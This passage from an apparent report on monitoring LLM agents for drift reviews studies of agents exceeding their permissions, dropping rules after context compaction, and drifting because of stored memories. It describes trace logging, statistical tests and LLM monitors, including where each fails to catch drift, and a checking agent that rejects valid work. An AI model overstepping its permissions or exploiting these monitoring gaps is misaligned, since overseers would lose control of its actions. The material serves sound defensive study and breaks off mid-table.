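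A model's general obedience to its system prompt was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, yet it drifted readily after a takeover. Drift also depended on the task, and most models recovered from inherited drift in a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank patients. Each experiment used only 5 or 10 random variations, so small differences between models mean little.

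If the company upgraded the purchasing agent's model but kept the conversation history, the new model could inherit the old one's drift. After reading five months of cake orders, it might treat another as routine, even if it had refused to order cake in tests that started with an empty history. To trace the cause, an investigator would need to know which model wrote each earlier message and which of those messages the new model received.

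The same fields help when several agents share a job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different failure in these teams, where an agent puts its own role above the overall task. A common case is a checking agent that rejects results that are good enough. If a second agent reviewed the purchasing agent's orders and kept rejecting valid requests for toner, the office would run out, and a detector that looked only for forbidden purchases would miss the faulty rejections.

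### Overreach in ordinary tasks

Agents also exceed their permissions without any competing goal. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task can be completed within the agent's permissions but also offers a tempting shortcut that exceeds them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it can also search a manager's mailbox for more background.

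The benchmark defines an agent's boundary as *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*): the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may continue. A run counts as drift if any tool call matches an entry on a list of violations prepared for that task. The boundary depends partly on "implicit professional norms", so an agent can violate it without breaking a written instruction, and a company might reasonably disagree with some of the listed violations.

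| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
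| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped the most. Overstepping was rarely necessary, because on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it. A low drift rate can mean a model did very little, as with Llama-4-Maverick.

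On tasks where one of the three most drift-prone models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. An alarm that looks for change over time would therefore have little to detect.

Cao and colleagues then examined the first violation in each of 600 drifting runs, 200 each from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models. Three language models, deciding by majority vote, classified 85.4% of these violations as serving the task with no sign of error, and another 12.0% as serving the task but with signs of error. This suggests that agents usually overstep because it helps them do the job, and seldom by mistake.

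The judges agreed too little to support that second conclusion. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.085 for the reason behind the violation, so the split between 85.4% and 12.0% means little. Kappa was even lower, at 0.045, for whether the violation served the task at all, but raw agreement was 92.4%. Kappa can be very low when almost every case gets the same label, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.921. The judges therefore largely agreed that the violations served the task, as expected, since the benchmark's designers made the shortcuts useful. No human checked the judges' labels, so a company can't use the figures to determine how many violations come from confusion and how many from excessive helpfulness.

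When an employee asks for toner, the purchasing agent might overreach by searching the facilities manager's mailbox to find out which printers are in use. If it then ordered the right cartridge at the right price, the order record would show no problem. A reviewer could detect the overreach from the trace only if it listed every read as well as every purchase, with the tool, its arguments and the records it returned, and if someone had specified which data the task required.

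Excessive reading tended to happen in the first half of a run, and expansion of the task in the second half. The correlations between the two were weak (0.11 to 0.15), so the first is a poor warning of the second. Timing matters because restarting an agent does not undo changes it has made to other systems, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the purchasing agent has only read the wrong mailbox, the company can stop it before it orders anything. Once it has placed an unwanted order, someone has to cancel the order or return the goods.

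### Rules lost when the context is shortened

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a run gets long, the software around the model often replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out a rule that the agent was following.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models with nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, worked for a while, and then received a request that would break it. No model broke a rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction, the models did so in 30% of runs. In the task closest to the purchasing agent's, which prohibited purchases above $100, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

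Several checks point to the missing rule as the cause. In a subset of the runs, agents never violated a rule that the summary kept, but violated 38% of those it dropped. Length alone had no effect on the model GLM-5.1, which broke no rules in a long, unshortened context. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it violated the rule in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule brought this back to zero. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the agent's own model. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

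Rules in the system prompt did not decay when the software preserved that prompt during compaction. Violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user's instruction, 45 for rules in memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. The purchasing agent's $500 limit is in its system prompt, so it should survive if the company's software works this way. An instruction the manager gives during a run, such as "buy nothing from this seller until we settle the invoice dispute", is at much greater risk. Chen proposes copying such rules back into the context after every compaction. In the main tests this cut violations to zero and used about 47 tokens, though Chen reports that simple versions can still fail.

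The approved prompt's hash would match throughout, so it can't reveal this loss. The trace needs to include the text before and after each compaction, or at least a record of which standing rules were present each time the agent called the model. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) similarly argues that information can disappear between two components of a system while both report success, so an investigator needs a record of what the first sent and what the second received. The paper proposes two measures of such losses but does not test them as detectors.

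### Memories that change later actions

Memory can cause drift even when everything in it is true and harmless. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models personal facts about a user, then asked them to do unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the user's habit of skimming novels was a reason for the agent to choose a "quick" check of a large product catalogue over a "comprehensive" one.

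Dabas and colleagues counted how often critical settings changed for the worse compared with a run without memories. Memories that reflected a strong preference, such as impatience or thrift, changed between 38% and 83% of these settings, depending on the model. Neutral memories changed 5% to 12%. Some of the effect came from shared wording, as when a memory and a setting both contained "quick". With this overlap removed, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Drift also persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often dropped the personal context and stored a preference as a general instruction.

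The purchasing agent could record an employee's remark that she hates waiting for restaurant tables as "prefers fast options" in its memory. It might then pay for overnight delivery on every box of paper, and each order would still come from an approved seller and stay under $500.

To confirm that the memory was responsible, the company could rerun the order without it. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a systematic version of this test in *DriftGuard*. They restart the run twice from just before an action, once with the original memories and once with one memory rewritten to remove the suspect part. They then compare the next action and the final outcome, repeat the pair three times and take a majority vote. The purchasing agent's trace would need to include the exact text of each retrieved memory, the conversation up to that point, the tool results and the order's settings. The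 company should rerun both versions, because the provider may have changed the model since the original order.

Such replays are too slow to run before every action, so Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict their results. They tested it on memories that an attacker had planted, so the tests don't show how well it would catch an innocent remark about restaurants. Even with planted memories, false alarms could outnumber correct warnings. On one benchmark, about 4% of retrieved memories caused drift. At a setting that flagged 10% of harmless memories, the model caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, that is about 23 correct warnings and 96 false ones.

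### From the laboratory to the company

These experiments are good evidence that agents can drift without an attacker, but much weaker evidence of how often a company's agents will, because the researchers designed the conditions to produce drift. Arike and colleagues kept up the pressure throughout a run, and Chen always followed the compaction with a request for something forbidden. If one in 50 requests to the purchasing agent would break a spending rule, and every such request came after a compaction, then at Chen's 43% rate the agent would break the rule on about 0.9% of all requests.

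The way the scenarios were selected also raises the drift rates. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly rewrote theirs to produce as much drift as possible, and describe them as worst cases. Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped. About half the tasks failed the automatic checks and went to human reviewers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in those trials, had the highest drift rate in the results. A human audit of 20 finished tasks found that 12 met all five quality standards. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary use.

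The tools and settings were also simulated. No real money was involved, and no seller could refuse an order or phone the manager to query it. In a real deployment, checks like these might stop some drift before it did harm.

Other differences could make drift more common at work than in the laboratory. Agents in the fund had a clear choice between two goals, while a term like "office supplies" is open to interpretation. Cao and colleagues counted only the violations they had listed in advance, so they could have missed other ways a capable agent might overstep. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that a model had recognised the test, which may have changed its behaviour.

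None of these papers gives a drift rate for agents in real use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a figure of significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, but it comes from a simulation, and the survey treats it as only a rough order of magnitude. The experiments also don't cover GPT-6 Astra, so a company that builds its agent on Astra has even less evidence about drift.

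The company can estimate its own rate of departures by having someone compare a random sample of runs with the declared objective. If a careful reviewer reads 300 of the purchasing agent's runs and finds no departures, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 20 bad runs in every 2,000. The estimate applies only while the agent's work and model stay much the same.

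## Statistical tests on agent traces

A careful reviewer might need several days to read 300 of the purchasing agent's runs, and would have to start again if the model changed. Software can count events in every run at little cost and flag changes in the counts. But it can count only what the company records, which by default is much less than an investigator needs to trace the drift seen in experiments.

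### What one run leaves behind

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover agent runs, model calls and tool calls. The basic record is a span, which describes one timed operation, and the spans of one run form its trace.

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for toner. The agent looks up the printer in its memory, searches the catalogue and places an order. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the run as a whole, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the steps within it. As the two texts stood in April 2026, the run would leave this record:

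| Span | Normally recorded, if available | Recorded only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` (the whole run) | Agent's name, identifier and version; model requested and model that answered; tokens used | System prompt, messages, list of available tools |
| `retrieval` (the memory lookup) | Which data source the agent used | The query and the documents it returned |
| `execute_tool` (the catalogue search) | Tool's name, call identifier, any error | Search terms and results |
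| `execute_tool` (the order) | Tool's name, call identifier, any error | Items, seller, price and confirmation |

With the default settings, orders for toner and for a birthday cake leave the same record, which shows only that the agent called the ordering tool and no error occurred. The optional columns hold most of what an investigator would need to trace a lost rule or a misleading memory. They also list the available tools, so without them a new tool may not appear in the trace until the agent uses it.

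The defaults are reasonable because prompts and answers are long, expensive to store, and often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies store this content separately in production, under tighter access rules, and put a reference to it in the span. The April text still had a "TODO" where a common format for those references should be.

Companies may also keep only a sample of their traces to reduce storage costs. A random sample roughly preserves the proportions of common actions but can easily miss rare ones. If the company keeps 10% of its traces, it has a 47% chance of keeping at least one of six monthly cake orders.

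### A convention still in development

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unstable in late 2026. The April texts labelled every field specific to generative AI "Development". Their stable fields, such as error type and server address, are general ones that other software also uses. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* records that the conventions have since moved to a separate repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and finds no official release there as of 21 August. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a consultancy's assessment, also finds no tagged release and recommends the conventions for trial use. The conventions therefore count as a preview on the maturity scale.

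A change in how an agent's activity is recorded can look like drift in the agent itself. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, older recording software should keep using the field names of version 1.36 or earlier unless the company opts in to newer ones. When the company switches, a dashboard that counts calls by field name may show a sudden drop even though the agent is working as before. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers removing sensitive content and converting different formats into one before analysis.

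Coverage of models and agent frameworks is also uneven. Greptime (2026) described the recording library for OpenAI's models as the most mature and said community libraries cover Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reported that Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform in October, in public beta. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported on 12 November that each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time to connect. The project was testing whether AI agents could do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

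### From the trace to a dashboard

The simplest dashboards show speed and cost. The demonstration in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* charts how long model calls take and how many tokens they use. A jump in tokens per order could mean that the purchasing agent is reading files it doesn't need. To find out what the agent did, the company needs a tool that stores whole traces, and to notice gradual change it needs one that scores traces or compares them across periods.

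Langfuse and Arize Phoenix are open tools for storing and scoring traces. ClickHouse, a database company, bought Langfuse in January, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a post on DEV Community. Evidently, an open-source library, runs statistical tests to check whether two sets of data differ, such as last month's tool calls and this month's.

Among the commercial products, Sentry records model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, and charts tool calls over time. For scoring, it suggests exporting conversations to Langfuse, Phoenix or similar tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway that sits between agents and the models and tools they call. The gateway can log each call that passes through it, but not calls that bypass it, and the agent's code needs no changes beyond its connection settings. Snowflake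 has also announced Agent Observability, a monitoring product that will score live traffic with a language-model judge.

| Tool | Storing traces | Scoring them | Noticing change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse, Arize Phoenix | Yes | Code checks or a model judge | Scores that a company can compare between periods | Generally available, open source |
| Evidently | Works on data the company supplies | Yes | Statistical tests against a reference dataset | Generally available, open source |
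| Sentry | Yes | Through an exported dataset | Charts, and a recipe for a daily review by an AI agent | Generally available |
| Cortex AI Gateway | Yes, for calls that pass through it | Through queries the company writes | Counts of completed, failed and denied calls | Public preview |
| Snowflake's Agent Observability | Planned | Planned, with a model judge | Planned charts of quality over time | Announced for private preview |

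These descriptions of functions come mostly from the vendors and don't show how often an alarm would be right. As with Agent 365's logs, an outside seller would have to trust the company's own copy of the traces.

### The population stability index

Drift tests are much older than AI agents. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as order prices in March and April, by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The chi-squared test compares counts in categories. Both estimate how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed, so with a very large number of calls they will flag differences too small to matter.

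The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead. Lenders use it to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model. For each category *i*, with *p* as its old share and *q* as its new share,

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and above 0.25 means a large change.

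Suppose the engineers make escalation a tool call, so that the trace shows every time the purchasing agent refers a request to a person. Between spring and summer, the mix of its calls changes as follows:

| Call | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(50/60) = 0.018 |
| Order | 30% | 45% | 0.15 × ln(45/30) = 0.061 |
| Escalate | 10% | 5% | −0.05 × ln(5/10) = 0.035 |
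| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.114 |

The total of about 0.11 is a moderate change, but the individual contributions are more informative. The agent used to place three orders for every request it escalated, and now it places nine. It may be approving purchases that it should refer to the manager, or staff may have learned not to ask for things that need the manager's approval, such as cake. Swapping the old and new shares gives the same total, so the index would be just as high if the agent had become more cautious.

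The rule of thumb also ignores the number of calls. If nothing has changed and each period has 100 independent calls, chance alone will push a three-category index above about 0.12 one time in 20, so 0.11 would be unremarkable. With 1,000 calls per period, the limit is about 0.012, and 0.11 would be strong evidence of a change. Real calls are not independent (a search usually precedes an order), so the company should treat these limits as too low.

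### A new season and a batch of gift cards

In September the approved sellers bring out new product lines. The agent has to search more before it finds the right paper, so the mix moves from 60/30/10 to 75/15/10. The index is now about 0.14, higher than in the summer, although the agent is doing exactly what the manager wants. If this set off an alarm, someone would end up investigating a change in a seller's catalogue.

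In October the agent starts buying gift cards instead of paper, but its actions are still 60% searches, 30% orders and 10% escalations. Because these shares haven't changed, every logarithm in the index is zero. The index is therefore also zero, and would be even if every order were for gift cards.

The company could catch the gift cards by applying the test to classes of goods rather than tool names. It would need to record the contents of orders, which OpenTelemetry makes optional, and classify the goods. If a class never appeared in the baseline, the formula divides by zero, so software usually substitutes a small share for the zero. If gift cards make up 1% of the new orders, a substitute of 0.1% gives an index of about 0.02 and a substitute of 0.01% gives about 0.05, neither of which would raise an alarm. A rule that flags any class of goods missing from the baseline works better.

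Even then, the test wouldn't catch the birthday cakes, which have been in the baseline from the start.

The formula does not include the declared objective. A high index is evidence that the agent's actions, or the requests it receives, have changed, and it can help to date the change, but it does not show whether the new behaviour is closer to the objective or further from it. A low index is evidence only that the agent is performing the counted actions about as often as before, not that it is pursuing the right goal.

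After an alarm, someone therefore has to find the cause. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several under model drift, including changes in what users ask for, feedback loops, refreshed search indexes and altered configuration. The company can distinguish some of these causes by rerunning its fixed regression tasks with a saved copy of the old catalogue. If the agent handles the tasks with the same mix of calls as before, the change probably came from the requests or the catalogue. If the mix has changed on these tasks too, the company should suspect the agent's own parts, including a model that its provider has altered.

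### Nautilus Compass and its anchor texts

A test can take the agent's objective into account by comparing a run with written examples of good and bad behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (Chunxiao Wang, 2026) describes an open-source detector for coding agents that does this without access to the model. Its examples, called anchors, are short sentences. A positive anchor describes good practice, such as checking that a website works after an update, and a negative anchor describes a mistake the user has complained about.

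The detector works on the user's prompt, not on what the agent does:

1. An embedding model turns the prompt and every anchor into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The software measures the similarity between the prompt and each anchor.
3. It averages the three best matches among the positive anchors, does the same for the negative ones, and subtracts the second average from the first.
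4. A result above 0.05 counts as aligned and one below −0.032 as a deviation. A very close match with any single negative anchor also counts as a deviation.
5. After a deviation, the software adds a warning to the text the agent's model reads.

Wang tested the detector on 100 invented prompts, half of them labelled as deviations. The measure was ROC AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random deviation as more suspicious than a random acceptable prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.51 when the anchors were abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". Rewriting the anchors as concrete sentences about tasks raised it to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it further to 0.84. Wang then rephrased 10 misclassified prompts as new negative anchors and tested again on the same 100 prompts, and the score rose to 0.92.

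Wang acknowledges that this last figure is weak evidence of performance on new prompts. The abstract claims 0.83 on a separate set drawn from real coding sessions, but the section on that test says the results are still to come. The jump from 0.51 to 0.79 is more useful, because it suggests that a company can't simply paste its policy into such a detector and expect it to work.

Wang also checked whether the warnings improved behaviour. Six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without a warning, and a seventh model scored the answers. The average score rose only from 0.830 to 0.840. Of four types of behaviour, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, and one significant result among four is weak evidence that the warnings help.

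For the purchasing agent, a negative anchor such as "order a cake for the office party" would probably flag an employee's request for a cake. It would miss a cake that the agent reordered overnight, because there would be no user prompt to compare. The detector mainly measures what people ask of an agent. It is a research prototype, and at the time of writing it was in use only by its developer and in a small private deployment.

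### The Invariant Measurement Layer

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) looks at the agent's actions instead. Its Invariant Measurement Layer records how an agent behaves over its first 50 steps and never updates that record. It then combines three weighted measures into one score: the change in the mix of tools (40%), the average risk of the tools in use on a preset scale (35%), and the change in how many levels deep the agent delegates work to other agents (25%). It measures the change in tools with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the PSI but stays finite when a new category appears.

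Fernandez also offers a proof that permission checks can't reveal this kind of drift. If neither the accepted mix of actions nor the drifted mix breaks a rule, the checks return the same answer for both, and nothing computed from that answer can distinguish them. The argument holds only if acceptable behaviour depends on something the rules leave out. If the procurement manager cared only that no order exceeded $500, checking each order would be enough.

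The tests used scripted drift. In the main one, the share of safe tools fell steadily from 75% to 15% while the share of more sensitive tools rose, with no forbidden tool in use. Others increased the depth of delegation or shifted several things together. The delays before the score crossed the alarm threshold varied widely:

| Test | Steps from the start of drift to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Workflow in n8n, an automation tool | 9 |
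| Deeper delegation, 300-step run | 80 |
| Agent built with the LangGraph framework, six runs | 118 to 140 |
| Changing tools, 300-step run | 206 |
| Combined shift, 300-step run | 208 |
| Deeper delegation, 1,000-step run | 286 |
| Changing tools, 1,000-step run | 744 |
| Combined shift, 1,000-step run | 752 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 9 to 258 steps for the delay between the onset of drift and its detection. The 258 figure is measured from the start of a run in which drift began at step 50, so the delay was 208 steps. The range also leaves out the longer runs, where the same change happened more slowly. The fastest result used a threshold of 0.30 instead of 0.20, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

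In both runs with changing tools, the alarm came after about four-fifths of the shift. A PSI against the same frozen record would pass 0.25 after about two-fifths of the shift, given enough calls to measure the shares accurately. The late alarms may therefore be due more to the choice of score and threshold than to any difficulty in detecting the drift.

No language model chose the actions in these tests. In the LangGraph runs, a stand-in program picked tools according to preset probabilities, and Fernandez leaves tests with live models to future work. The paper also gives no false-positive rate. In its worked example, the agent's accepted behaviour scored 0.15 against a threshold of 0.20, so ordinary variation might often set off alarms. This detector would also miss the gift cards, since they involve the same tools, risk scores and depth of delegation.

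### Choosing and renewing a baseline

The baseline should consist of runs that a person has compared with the declared objective and accepted. Using the agent's first month is more convenient, but the cakes example shows the problem with it. For the purchasing agent, the accepted runs should include busy and quiet weeks and at least one change of catalogue, or the first new season will look like drift. Orders that employees request and orders that the agent places overnight should have separate baselines, because a change in the share of each could otherwise look like drift. The company should also store the prompt's hash, the model's name, the tool list and the version of the recording convention with the baseline, so that it knows which system the baseline describes.

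The company can then set the alarm threshold from its own data instead of using the rule of thumb. The simplest method is to compare accepted weeks with each other and choose a value that their differences rarely exceed. Checking many measures can still produce frequent false alarms. If accepted weeks exceed each threshold 5% of the time, a company that checks 20 measures every week can expect about one false alarm a week.

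A baseline needs renewing when the company deliberately changes the agent or its job, for instance by approving a new tool or adding furniture to the list of permitted goods. Somebody should review a fresh sample of runs first. An alarm alone is a bad reason to renew, because whatever caused it would then count as normal. The old baseline is worth keeping so that the company can measure how far the agent has moved over several renewals.

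Baselines that update themselves save this work, but they can hide slow drift. Suppose the purchasing agent escalates a little less and orders a little more each month, and its mix moves from 60/30/10 to 60/38/2 over eight months. The index never exceeds 0.005 when each month is compared with the one before, but it reaches about 0.15 against the original baseline. Even the original baseline triggers no alarm until the eighth month, when the agent is escalating only a fifth as often as it used to.

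Fernandez compared a detector that used the frozen record with one that used the agent's own recent history. As the tools changed, the history-based detector's score peaked at 0.39 and then fell to 0.27 while the drift continued, because the drifted behaviour had become part of the history used for comparison. This illustrates the problem well, but it is not a fair comparison of the detectors, because their scores use different scales and the history-based one was near its peak when the frozen one first raised an alarm. A company can reasonably run both, using recent history to catch sudden changes and a fixed baseline to catch slow ones.

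Users can teach a detector to accept drift too. In Nautilus Compass, they can mark a warning as a false alarm. Wang's software then cuts the weight of the negative anchor responsible by 30% and proposes the user's prompt as a new positive anchor. It adopts the revised set of anchors automatically only if the AUC on its test prompts rises by more than 0.005. If users keep dismissing valid warnings about one kind of drift, this check will stop the detector from learning to accept it only if the test prompts include an example of that drift.

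## Judging an agent's actions against its stated purpose

Anyone who read the purchasing agent's October orders would notice that it was buying gift cards instead of paper. Statistical tests on tool calls miss this because they count actions without comparing them with a goal. A language model can make that comparison when given a trace, a written goal and instructions for judging. It returns a verdict or a score, usually with a reason. Researchers call such a system a monitor.

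Meta's AlignmentCheck compares each action with what the user asked for, while a monitor from Microsoft researchers compares a run with what the company deployed the agent to do. The choice matters because these two goals can conflict, as when an employee asks the purchasing agent for gift cards.

### AlignmentCheck and the user's request

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source security toolkit that Meta released in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as experimental, although Meta uses the toolkit in production. AlignmentCheck is mainly meant to catch prompt injection that has already changed what an agent is doing.

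The check runs each time the agent chooses an action. The monitoring model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps, and the chosen action with the agent's reasoning. It does not receive tool results such as web pages, so instructions planted in them are less likely to reach it. The model then describes the action, reasons about it, and judges whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal, answering true or false.

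Its instructions are lenient. They include the rule "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned", and they allow actions that are related to the request but don't directly serve it. In one example, a user wants a summary of news about renewable energy. Searching for recent articles passes, but reading the user's private notes "to gather more context" does not. A purchasing agent that searches a manager's mailbox for printer models falls somewhere between these two cases, because the search is intrusive but helps with an order for toner.

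Meta tested the monitor on 600 simulated scenarios, half of them with planted instructions. With Llama 4 Maverick as the monitoring model, it caught over 83% of the hijacked runs and flagged 2.5% of the others. Smaller models raised more false alarms. In one published example, a shopping agent followed planted text and listed a user's saved apartments. All six Llama models flagged the action, but the smallest model's explanation was about a product search instead of the action under review, and would have misled a reviewer who relied on it.

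Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether agents with tools resist prompt injection. AlignmentCheck cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%. It also cut the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, because the researchers counted a wrongly flagged run as a failure. That drop implies a false alarm on about one in ten of the runs that agents had completed correctly. A single alarm is enough to flag a run, so even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of actions will flag about 10% of ten-step runs if its errors are independent.

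The check also takes time. In a published trace, it took 0.9 seconds on the first step and 1.5 on the second. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* tells users to set up a key for Together, which hosts AI models. A company that follows those instructions should expect parts of its traces to go to an outside service.

### The Intent Profile and the agent's purpose

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft start from a different reference, which they call the Intent Profile. A language model writes the profile once for each agent from three sources, in this order of precedence:

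1. Organisational intent: company policy, legal duties and security rules.
2. Role intent: the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does.
3. Developer intent: the agent's system prompt, tools, data sources and workflows.

A lower-ranked source can fill in details that a higher-ranked one leaves open, but it can't permit what the higher-ranked one forbids. If company policy bans buying gift cards because they can be spent like cash, an engineer can't allow it by editing the purchasing agent's prompt.

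The monitor judges the user's request against the profile, rather than building the profile from it, because the request may be mistaken, outside the agent's job or malicious. The limits that the procurement manager writes for the agent's role belong in the profile, but the monitor judges her requests to the agent like any other user's.

The profile has five parts. A short one for the purchasing agent might read:

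| Part | Contents | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission and expected results | Keep the office stocked with the supplies staff use at work |
| Function | Permitted tasks | Search catalogues, order office supplies, refer everything else to the procurement manager |
| Tools | Permitted tools and conditions on their use | Order from approved sellers only, up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month |
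| Data | Permitted sources and uses | Read catalogues and the supply facts in memory, but no mailboxes |
| Boundaries | Prohibitions, and when to refuse or refer | Never buy food, gifts, gift cards or furniture, and refer such requests to the manager |

The profile can express the rule about office supplies that a signed payment mandate could not. The rule is written in ordinary language, so a model has to interpret it.

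Copty and colleagues define intent drift formally. Let *P* be the profile, *aₜ* the agent's behaviour at step *t*, and *hₜ* the context at that step. The function *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) equals 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. A run *τ* shows intent drift when at least one step is inconsistent:

Drift(*τ*, *P*) ⇔ there is a step *t* for which *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) = 0

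Suppose the purchasing agent searches for paper, reads a seller's page and orders $300 of gift cards. The first two steps score 1 and the third scores 0, so the run has drifted. If an employee asks for gift cards and the agent refers the request to the manager, every step scores 1, because the agent acted within its purpose even though the request was outside it. The same is true if the agent reads planted instructions and ignores them.

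The definition treats one unnecessary look at a mailbox the same as a $300 purchase, so a company needs a separate way to rank alarms by seriousness. It also covers only actions, so an agent that fails to cancel extra standing orders after an office move may leave no step that scores 0. In experiments on simulated funds, agents often drifted by failing to act.

Nobody can compute *C* exactly, so the monitor estimates it. Copty and colleagues do not claim that a clean result proves the agent kept to its purpose.

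### One gift-card order through both monitors

The same $300 order can come about in several ways. Going by each monitor's instructions and reference, these are the verdicts to expect:

| How the order came about | AlignmentCheck | Profile-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asked for gift cards as staff prizes | Passes, because the agent did what the user asked | Flags it, because the agent should have referred the request |
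| An employee asked for paper, and a seller's page contained planted instructions | Flags it, because gift cards have nothing to do with the request | Flags it |
| An employee asked for greeting cards, and the agent misread the request | Probably passes, because the order is related to the request | Flags it |
| The agent placed the order overnight, with no request | Depends on what the company supplies as the goal | Flags it |

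The profile-based monitor does better here largely because whoever wrote the profile thought to prohibit gift cards. If the profile listed only "office supplies", the monitoring model would have to decide whether gift cards from a stationery seller qualify. An error in the profile also affects every run, while a badly worded request affects only one.

The profile can also be too strict. If the manager approves the prizes herself and tells the agent to buy them, the monitor will still flag the order unless someone records the exception in the profile. A company that makes many exceptions will get many alarms about purchases it wanted.

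The monitors differ partly because of configuration. AlignmentCheck's instructions describe the user's message as the "legitimate objective of the system", so a company could put the agent's standing purpose in that field for comparison with overnight orders. But the lenient rules would still apply, so AlignmentCheck might count a gift card from an approved seller as related to keeping the office stocked.

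The birthday cakes are a better example of the profile's usefulness. A profile that prohibits food needs no baseline, so the monitor could flag the first cake in the first month.

### Classifying 887 invented requests

The first experiment by Copty and colleagues tested whether a model with the profile could classify requests before an agent acted on them. There were four classes:

- Benign requests fit the agent's purpose.
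- Out-of-scope requests don't fit it, but the user means no harm.
- Abusive requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else.
- Malicious requests try to compromise security.

An employee's request that the purchasing agent buy a cake is out of scope if made innocently, but abusive if the employee knows the rules and is trying to use the agent for personal shopping.

The examples are synthetic. A program first set the agent, the action and the correct class, and GPT-5.4 then wrote a matching request and company policies. A second model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected examples that didn't fit their class. Of 1,000 candidates, 887 passed this check and some simpler ones. These examples cover 35 agents. People reviewed 100 of the examples and agreed with 98 of the labels.

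A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then classified the requests when given different amounts of information. The researchers scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, which counts each class equally.

| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
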